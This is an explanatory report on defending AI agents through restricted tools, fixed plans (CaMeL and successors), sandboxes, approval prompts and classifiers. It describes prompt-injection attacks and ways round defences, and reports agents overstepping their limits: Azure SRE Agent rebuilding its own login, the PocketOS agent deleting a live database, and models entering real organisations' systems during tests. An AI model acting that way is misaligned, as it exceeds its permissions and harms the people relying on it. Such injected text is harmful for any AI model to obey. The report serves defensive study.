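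Removing the powerful tools would bring all these rates to zero. Neither study tested removal, so its effect on task completion is unknown. Every task would still have been possible, because each modest tool works on the second call, but some agents might have given up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often tried each modest tool once, reported the errors and stopped. It completed 20% of the tasks, and the instruction raised this to 32%. It is therefore sensible to remove the powerful tools and tell the agent to retry. Offices where a modest tool is sometimes inadequate would need a way to grant the stronger one for a single task, with approval from someone other than the agent.

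### What removing tools cannot stop

An agent that pays bills needs a payment tool. In an AgentDojo scenario, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker wants as much money as possible sent to a different account. Taking away the payment tool would prevent the theft, but the agent couldn't pay the bill. Rules like Progent's can cap the amount or restrict the recipient. But if the account number appears only in the bill, the rule depends on a document that the attacker may have written. Somebody then has to check the number, or the company has to keep its own list of approved suppliers.

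Some attacks do not need a forbidden action. A hotel can hide text in its listing that tells any agent choosing a hotel to recommend that one. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that only change what the agent writes. In the email example, the hidden line could still put a false budget figure into the summary, and the user might act on it.

Permissions that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Suppose one agent reads payroll files and writes reports to a shared folder, while another reads that folder and emails customers. Neither can send salaries to outsiders by itself, but an injected instruction could make the first copy them into the folder and the second email them out. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing each permission separately will miss such cases. Such a review may also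 miss an agent that cannot open sensitive files but can approve someone else's request to open them.

Parisel proposes to map which agents can influence each other, either through something that one writes and another reads or through direct messages. The map includes only links that span a large enough part of the company. For two resources, such as a payroll folder and a customer mailing list, the span is

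d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. If the only unit they share is the whole company, D is 0 and the span is between 0.5 and 1. If they sit in the same department, one level down, it is between 0.125 and 0.25.

The company chooses a threshold for linking agents. A threshold of 0.4, for example, would link the payroll and customer agents if they can message each other, but not two agents whose access is confined to one department. A reviewer then looks at what all the linked agents could do together.

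Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company and does not test it on a real one, so it is unclear how many dangerous combinations the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise. Acting on a warning also limits what the agents can do. The company could stop the second agent from reading the shared folder, but the two agents could then no longer do any legitimate work that relied on that access.

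## Agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text

An agent that pays bills has to keep its payment tool, so hiding tools cannot fully protect it. Another limit is to make the agent choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. That text can then fill in values, such as a name or an amount, but it cannot add actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give a strict version of this principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

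The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which splits an assistant into two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans tool use, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

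### One request, step by step

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns this into a short program in a restricted form of Python.

| Step in the program | What carries it out | Origin of the values |
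|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | Mail tool | The email's sender, so untrusted |
| Extract Bob's address from it | Quarantined model | The email, so untrusted |
| Send the reminder to that address | Mail tool, after a policy check | Message from the user's request, address from the email |

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The privileged model wrote the program before the mail tool fetched the email, so the instruction cannot add a forwarding step. The instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return an email address.

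The attacker could still make the model reading the email return the wrong address, and Willison's original design had no defence against that. CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line and tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. The address inherits the email's untrusted tag. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The reminder goes out automatically only if the user already trusts the address; otherwise, the software asks the user. A policy can also stop the program from sending a private document to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

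The interpreter enforces all this outside the models, but somebody has to write and update the policies. Willison is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Each unfamiliar address also triggers another approval request, with the usual risk that users will approve it without checking.

### Which attacks the guarantee covers

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking part of AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action outside the user's task, such as making a payment when the agent was asked to summarise transactions. A program fixed in advance normally defeats these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the program already contains the action the attacker wants, so the defence depends on the policies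 or on the model not being fooled.

An attacker who controls only the values used in a fixed plan can still do a lot of damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with the information its sender wants. A fixed program can extract the question, search the mailbox and send a reply. But the email determines what the program searches for, so a stranger could ask for something confidential and the program would send it without departing from its plan. A policy on who may read each message could prevent this, but someone would have to write it.

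The plan can also be too loose to protect the agent. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' test runs, the privileged model wrote a program with a loop that could call any tool the file named. With policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tagging. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to yes and changes it to no only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email if "rich" is still yes, which reveals that the balance is high. A planner that has read only an honest user's request would rarely write such a program, so this is a smaller worry than a stranger supplying the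 search term.

### What the protection costs

Fixing the program in advance makes an agent fail more tasks, even with no policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent hands out professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program needed a step that nobody could predict before seeing the data. In other cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program used it.

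Policy checks can reduce task completion even more. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of runs with the checks off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the rate fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. There were only 16 tasks, so the margins of error exceed 20 points. But a similar system, TypeGuard, had a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 completed to 8. CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 under the same conditions.

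The checks prevented few attacks because the fixed program and the models' own resistance had already stopped nearly all of them. Across the two models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. The checks therefore prevented about 0.8 successful attacks per hundred attempts, but the agents completed about 31 fewer tasks per hundred. If one task in a hundred contains an attack and a completed task is worth $5, the checks are worth using only if a successful attack costs more than about $19,000. They could be justified for an agent that can empty a company's bank account, but hardly for one that can only misfile a document. Attackers who tailored their text to the likely program would probably succeed more often, which would lower the threshold.

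How much the whole design helps also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect weak attacks, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

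CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. For most office work, the extra tokens probably matter less than the failed tasks.

### Successors to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks stayed on, twice CaMeL's rate with checks. Before the real run, it tests its program on made-up tool results and fixes the errors, so no outside text influences the repairs. Its planner can also "endorse" a value in advance, for instance by declaring that the program may use the account number in a particular bill. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify the rules RANDORI's interpreter uses to tag values, and this verification excludes leaks like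 the one involving the bank balance.

Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded. In both cases, the user asked the agent to make a payment using details in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Tracking the account number's source does not stop this attack, because the number came from the file the user named. Forbidding endorsements does stop it, but also blocks legitimate requests of the same kind. With endorsements forbidden, one model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36.

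*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another successor to CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. In the paper's example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and costly analysis. CaMeLoT examines every path through the program first. If it finds one that breaks the rule, it gives that path to the planner as an example so that the planner can repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

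Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, and its privileged model wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

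The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. It cut the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero and lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. Multi-CaMeL is probably worth the lower completion rate for a company that already runs CaMeL on several connected agents, because without it CaMeL's guarantee holds only until one agent hands over to another.

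### Agents that operate a screen

Planning everything in advance is much harder for an agent that uses a browser or desktop than for one that calls tools with fixed effects, such as sending email. A mouse click may log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen. Many of the available actions also appear only after earlier clicks, as *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out.

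In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the planner write many branches. At each branching point, one quarantined model describes the screen, and another answers a yes-or-no question about that description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The program then follows the branch written for that answer. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. They used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

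Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. For that figure, they allowed five attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. A user who can't tell which attempt worked would get results closer to the first-attempt figure.

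Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and because the program already contained a step for dismissing such notices, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. Some of these attacks also got past an extra model added to check the agent's reading of the screen against the screen itself. A fixed plan still prevents an attacker from adding a new action, but it offers much less protection when the planned action is a click that could have almost any effect.

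### Simpler designs

Many agents do one narrow job and don't need an interpreter like CaMeL's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer did not foresee | Trigger an action on the list |
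| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside data | Choosing a step in the light of an earlier result | Change the details of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer | Tasks that do not split into separate documents | Distort the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | A planner that can see the content | Alter the extracted values |
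| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first | Steps the program did not anticipate | Alter values, or the text of a message |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that draw on the request's wording | Plant instructions in the data the model retrieves |

An accounts department could use map-reduce to find this month's invoices. One model reads each file and answers only yes or no, and another model emails the matching files to the accountants. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent send other files. Restricting the first model to yes or no takes away very little that the department needs, because that model only has to sort files.

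A fixed list of actions is safer but often too restrictive. If an agent has to organise a messy folder by subject, limiting it to hard-coded commands loses most of the benefit of using a language model. Some risk also remains, because commands that find and move files could copy sensitive ones to a public drive if an attacker controls which files are chosen and where they go. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can give reliable safety guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular jobs. This is good advice for a company with a few repetitive tasks, but it does not help people who want one assistant for everything.

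### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also limit which capabilities an agent combines, without tracking individual values. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

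An attacker can steal data through an AI assistant only if the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send messages. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an assistant to collect private messages from the inbox and send them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, by running it without any private data, or by letting it send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The last option is the most practical for ordinary email, since an assistant that can't read email from strangers or see the inbox would be of little use.

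An agent can change its permissions partway through a session. It might browse the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its external connections before it opens internal files. This order keeps the agent from sending private data out, even if hostile text from the web is still in its memory. If it regained its connections while it could read the files, it would have all three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the ability to communicate externally.

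When a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. It acknowledges that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, fit this requirement poorly. Personal agents with broad access to their owners' accounts have the same problem. Meta also notes that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers.

The rule is much cruder than CaMeL, which lets one agent have all three properties and restricts what data can flow between them. But a developer can apply the rule in an afternoon, and it does not depend on a model writing a good program.

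### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers a similar restriction as a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans whose administrators manage their users' accounts. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to smaller businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

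Lockdown Mode mostly removes the third of Meta's properties. ChatGPT can still read untrusted pages and private files, but it has few ways to send anything out. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, the setting makes these changes:

- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date.
- Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web, and Agent Mode are off.
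- ChatGPT cannot fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor cannot connect to the network.
- On personal and smaller business accounts, connected apps lose live access and the power to make changes where these conflict with the protection.

Stored pages matter because requesting a web page can leak data. An attacker could instruct ChatGPT to open an address containing a customer's name, and the attacker's server would record the name. If ChatGPT reads only OpenAI's stored copy, no request reaches the attacker.

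The setting is optional because it removes features that many people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI says most users don't need it, and originally aimed it at a small group, including executives and security teams at prominent organisations. That advice seems reasonable for someone who mainly asks about recipes, but less so for someone who has connected a mailbox containing medical letters and doesn't know the setting exists. The announcement gives no figures for how many attacks the mode prevents or how many tasks it makes impossible, so customers have to judge for themselves whether the protection is worth the lost features.

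Lockdown Mode also has several gaps. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. In workplaces where administrators control the apps, the mode does not switch off every app, so a badly chosen one could still leak data. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users with a personal account can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it less annoying to keep on the rest of the time. But they are most likely to turn it off when a task needs the web, which is also when the agent is likely to read text written by strangers.

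### The tasks that suffer most

Fixed plans work worst when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. Willison's 2023 article opens with a user who wants an assistant to add the action items from Julia's latest email to a to-do list. A fixed plan can handle this because the assistant only has to copy text. If the user wants the assistant to carry out the items, the tools it needs depend on the email's contents, so the assistant must either keep to its plan and fail or let the email's text determine its actions.

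Fixing software is another example. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that each repair changes what the next failure looks like, so nobody can write out all the steps beforehand. Even a summary may need a change of plan. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising a reported software problem, learns that the problem depends on a second one, and decides to cover both. The user would welcome this, although technically the agent has changed its task because of text on a web page.

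Researchers are now trying to let outside text have a limited influence on the plan. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that fails a step can report only a reason from a predetermined list. Software then repairs the rest of the plan using a fixed set of changes. If the list had 16 reasons, a malicious agent could influence each repair only by choosing one of them. That would suit predictable failures, such as a service being unavailable, but not a request that nobody anticipated. *Trident* (2026) addresses requests like Julia's, where which tools the agent calls, and how often, must depend on an email's content. It passes that content through a channel that limits how much it can affect the plan.

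A looser approach lets the agent replan freely but controls what it sees and sends. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the agent a short summary of each sensitive document and a reference number in place of the full text. When the agent wants to send something, separate software checks the exact request, including the recipient, before retrieving the document. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 31.5% to 0.6% and lowered ordinary task completion from 70.1% to 60.8%. Hostile text in a summary can still lead the agent to choose a bad action, so the protection depends on the rules for approving requests. For work that nobody can plan in advance, this approach may be better than a fixed program that cannot finish the job.

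## Coding agents confined to a sandbox

Most coding agents have a tool that can run almost any command on the developer's computer, because nobody can plan every step of a software repair in advance. A list of safe commands would not help much, since the same command can delete a temporary file or a year's work.

Developers can approve each action, give the agent free access, or restrict the environment and let the agent work freely inside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares these options for the company's coding agent. Approving each action takes a lot of clicking. Skipping all permission requests takes no effort but offers no protection. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new capability and make an opening in it for any task that needs the network.

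### What the sandboxes block

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). According to Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing*, commands can by default change files only in the project folder, though they can read most files on the computer. A proxy program outside the sandbox handles network traffic and asks the user before connecting to a new address. The operating system enforces these limits on every program that a command starts, so malicious code in a software package the agent installs cannot change the developer's login settings.

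The file and network limits depend on each other. With free network access, a hijacked agent could send an attacker the developer's SSH keys, which unlock other computers. With free access to files, it could alter the system to give itself network access.

Codex has similar limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says network access is off by default and the operating system typically confines the agent to the current workspace. A separate policy determines when Codex must ask before it acts. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

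Users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, although administrators can make it refuse. The sandbox covers only commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and any outside services the user has connected follow separate rules. Docker, a popular program for packaging software, doesn't work inside the sandbox. A developer can let Docker commands run outside it, but without its protection.

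An agent can also leak data through an approved address, because approval covers everything the agent can do there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such an attack on Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that ran inside a virtual machine. The network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for those servers. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now rejects requests that lack the session's own token.

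### Approval fatigue

According to Anthropic, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% because the agent can run most commands inside it without asking. This figure doesn't show how many tasks fail because the sandbox blocks something they need.

Fewer interruptions should also reduce the "rubber stamp" approvals that Shavit and colleagues worried about, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping by itself, since most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

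Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

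The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. Real users probably do somewhat better, but they would have to do far better for approval to be a reliable safeguard. The sandbox would keep a session of 100 requests well below the point where testers paid the least attention, but even early in a session, testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

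People also turn the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A developer who gets 100 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each loses about 17 minutes. The developer notices this delay every day but may never see an accident that the requests would have prevented. A sandbox that removes 84% of the requests cuts the time to less than three minutes, so the developer has much less reason to turn off the rest.

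Users do pay attention to some decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to do, whereas a single command may make sense only as part of a longer sequence. But approving a plan does not limit the commands the agent later runs.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

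In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions, including most commands, and blocks actions that look destructive or that the user has not authorised. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no check.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 850, while the two stages together blocked about 40. But the second stage also wrongly cleared some dangerous actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

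Anthropic found that in most of these misses the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so these cannot persuade it to approve an action, as they might persuade a human reviewer who reads them.

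When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than ending the task.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, compared with about 14% for the human testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the harm and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

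The classifier added little protection against prompt injection for the newest Claude models because they already resist most attacks. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on these models succeeded 0.09% of the time with no permission checks and never in auto mode. A similar review feature in Codex made a larger difference, cutting the success rate with GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the products might compare differently under attacks designed for each of them.

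Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes, though these teams may have been busier to begin with. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense if the reviewer is careful and sees few requests, but the tester study suggests that a tired reviewer would add little.

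A classifier does not replace a sandbox, because it has to judge what the user wants. In a February 2026 security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so they did not look suspicious. Auto mode should now never approve certain actions, including sending secrets elsewhere, but the classifier still has to recognise them. A network block would stop the transfer whoever requested it, unless the attacker's address was on the approved list.

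### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Developers usually watch a coding agent at least some of the time, but Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent sometimes investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems with nobody present. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe four occasions when the agent did something unsafe without any attacker involved.

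| What the agent did | Limit that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt a login process after its GitHub access expired, then stored the new credentials | Real credentials stay outside the agent's environment |
| Sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition website because it had no tool for reading images | The network blocks every destination that Microsoft has not allowed |
| Found a customer's secret credential and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it | Software removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them (an internal pilot) |
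| Shut down a virtual machine after three of five safety checks, when a logging service failed | Changes wait for a person's approval, and deletions are blocked |

The login incident was possible because the agent ran on the same machine as the software that controlled it. The agent read that software's code, worked out how the login worked and asked a researcher to complete the login. A stronger check on the same machine would not have solved this, because the agent could have altered or stopped it.

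Microsoft separated the model and the software that controls it from the commands the model writes, which now run in a small virtual machine. Inside that machine, the agent can install packages and start programs, but it cannot reach the software that sets its permissions.

The agent's tools still have to log in to other services. When a program in the virtual machine requests a credential, it receives a placeholder. A proxy outside the machine checks that the placeholder has not been used before and that it is being used for the right tool call, destination and operation. The proxy adds the real credential to the outgoing request only if these checks pass. An agent with permission to update one code repository therefore cannot use the placeholder to update another, and someone who stole the placeholder could not use it anywhere else.

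Microsoft also limits which tools, credentials and memories the agent can use during a session, based on the user's role. Otherwise, when several people share one agent, a junior employee could use it to make changes that they are not allowed to make themselves.

An action that these limits permit can still be a bad idea. Restarting a test machine is routine, but a command that may look the same could be disastrous on a machine that customers depend on. Mehta and Agarwal report that the agent can read without approval, needs approval for every change and cannot delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate check that would let low-risk changes through, based on the operation, its target and the strength of the evidence for making the change. Microsoft's documentation already describes an autonomous mode that skips approval for changes.

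Mehta and Agarwal do not report how many incidents the new design prevented or how many repairs it delayed. They also describe gaps that Microsoft has only recently closed, including one that let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool. Still, the incidents make a good case for putting the limits outside the agent, since in each one it was trying to do its job. Brooker argues more generally in *Agent Safety is a Box* that companies use agents because agents find unexpected ways to solve problems, and that this makes it hard to guarantee their behaviour by shaping how they reason.

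### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, says that in April 2026 the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, used an overly powerful credential to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took one request and nine seconds.

The agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised allowed this. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.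 The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

Crane says the agent later listed the safety rules it had broken. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it acted, but if it did have those rules, they did not stop it.

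Least privilege would have prevented the deletion. If the token had lacked permission to delete live storage, Railway would have refused the request no matter why the agent made it. The restriction probably would not have interfered with PocketOS's work, since a routine job in a test environment should not require deleting the live database.

A sandbox might not have prevented the deletion. Claude Code's default settings, for example, let commands read most of the computer, so an agent could still find a token in an unrelated file. The network limit would then not block the request if the developer had approved Railway's address, as a company that runs its systems on Railway might well have done. Requiring a person to confirm deletions would have given PocketOS another chance to stop the mistake, though a tired developer might have clicked "approve". Backups stored elsewhere would have made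 the deletion less damaging.

### When fewer tools work better

PocketOS's agent could have done its job without being able to delete the database. Some companies have found that agents work better with fewer tools, although having fewer tools does not always make them less powerful.

Vercel, a cloud company, has an internal agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about company data by translating each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that Vercel replaced a system of 18 specialised tools with a single tool that runs commands. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the agent worked 3.5 times as fast with 37% fewer tokens. The success rates would be the same if the test had only five questions and the old agent failed one, so the significance of the improvement depends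 heavily on the size of the test.

Vercel's *How Vercel removed 80% of their agent's tools with d0* confirms that the company removed the tools and gives their brittleness as the reason. Vercel had written a separate function for each business measure, so the agent could not easily answer a question that nobody had planned for. The new agent can write its own queries.

The agent's action space probably grew, because a command line can search files, run programs and combine them in ways that 18 narrow tools could not. The safety comes instead from giving the agent read-only access to the data warehouse. It can still write a wrong query and give somebody a wrong sales figure, but it can't use that access to delete the sales records.

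A command line isn't always the best choice. Vercel and the software-testing company Braintrust later compared approaches in *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (bash is a common command-line program). They concluded that SQL is still the most direct method for well-organised data and uses fewer tokens, while bash is better for exploring files and checking results.

GitHub made a similar change to its coding assistant, Copilot, in the VS Code editor. GitHub's *How we’re making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* says the company cut the default set from about 40 tools to 13. On benchmarks including SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified, which test agents on programming tasks, the success rate rose by two to five percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Responses arrived 400 milliseconds sooner on average. With the full set, the agent had sometimes ignored instructions, misused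 tools or called ones it didn't need.

GitHub sorted Copilot's other tools into four groups, such as tools for testing and for using the web, and the agent can open a group when it needs one. The 13 core tools include the terminal, so Copilot can still run commands. The change makes it easier for the model to choose a tool, but it would not stop an attacker who got the model to open another group or run a harmful command.

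Both results are weak evidence about safety because neither company measured whether harmful actions became rarer. To judge safety, a designer has to look at what the remaining tools can do. For example, an agent with one unrestricted command line can do more damage than an agent with 40 tools that only read files.

### Agents that act without sign-off

Many organisations have given agents more freedom without deciding what those agents may do. Of the 1,100 people who answered an October survey about their organisations' IT and security decisions, 70% said AI could now take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

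Three-quarters of the organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter said an agent had accessed data it should not have, and a similar share said an agent had started an action nobody approved. The survey does not establish that removing human approval caused these problems. Organisations that use agents more would have more incidents anyway, and those that monitor agents closely would notice more of them.

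According to Zorz, most respondents considered restricting AI's access more important than anticipating every danger. But only a quarter named defining the agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, so it ranked last. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says this is because it is hard to know in advance what a new agent will need, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful one. He says organisations postpone the limits until they understand the agent better, and then rarely add them.

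Organisations that give up human approval may lose less protection than it seems, if their staff were approving nearly everything. But they still need another limit, and it is easiest to add one before people come to depend on the access it would remove. An organisation could start an agent with read-only access and a short list of allowed network addresses, then use the record of blocked requests to decide what else the agent needs.

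## Anthropic's decision to cut its model tests off from the internet

Anthropic offers network limits to developers who use Claude Code, but in 2026 it found that some of its own tests were less isolated than it had thought. The tests measured how well Claude models could break into computers, and in a few runs the models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic responded by disconnecting its security tests, and later all its internal evaluations, from the live internet. Developers use evaluations to find out what a model can do and how it behaves, so limiting them can also make a model's dangers harder to see.

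### What the reviews found

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its security evaluations on 23 July and published its findings a week later.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Each test gave the model a fictional target and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the security safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, because the company wanted to measure what the models themselves could do.

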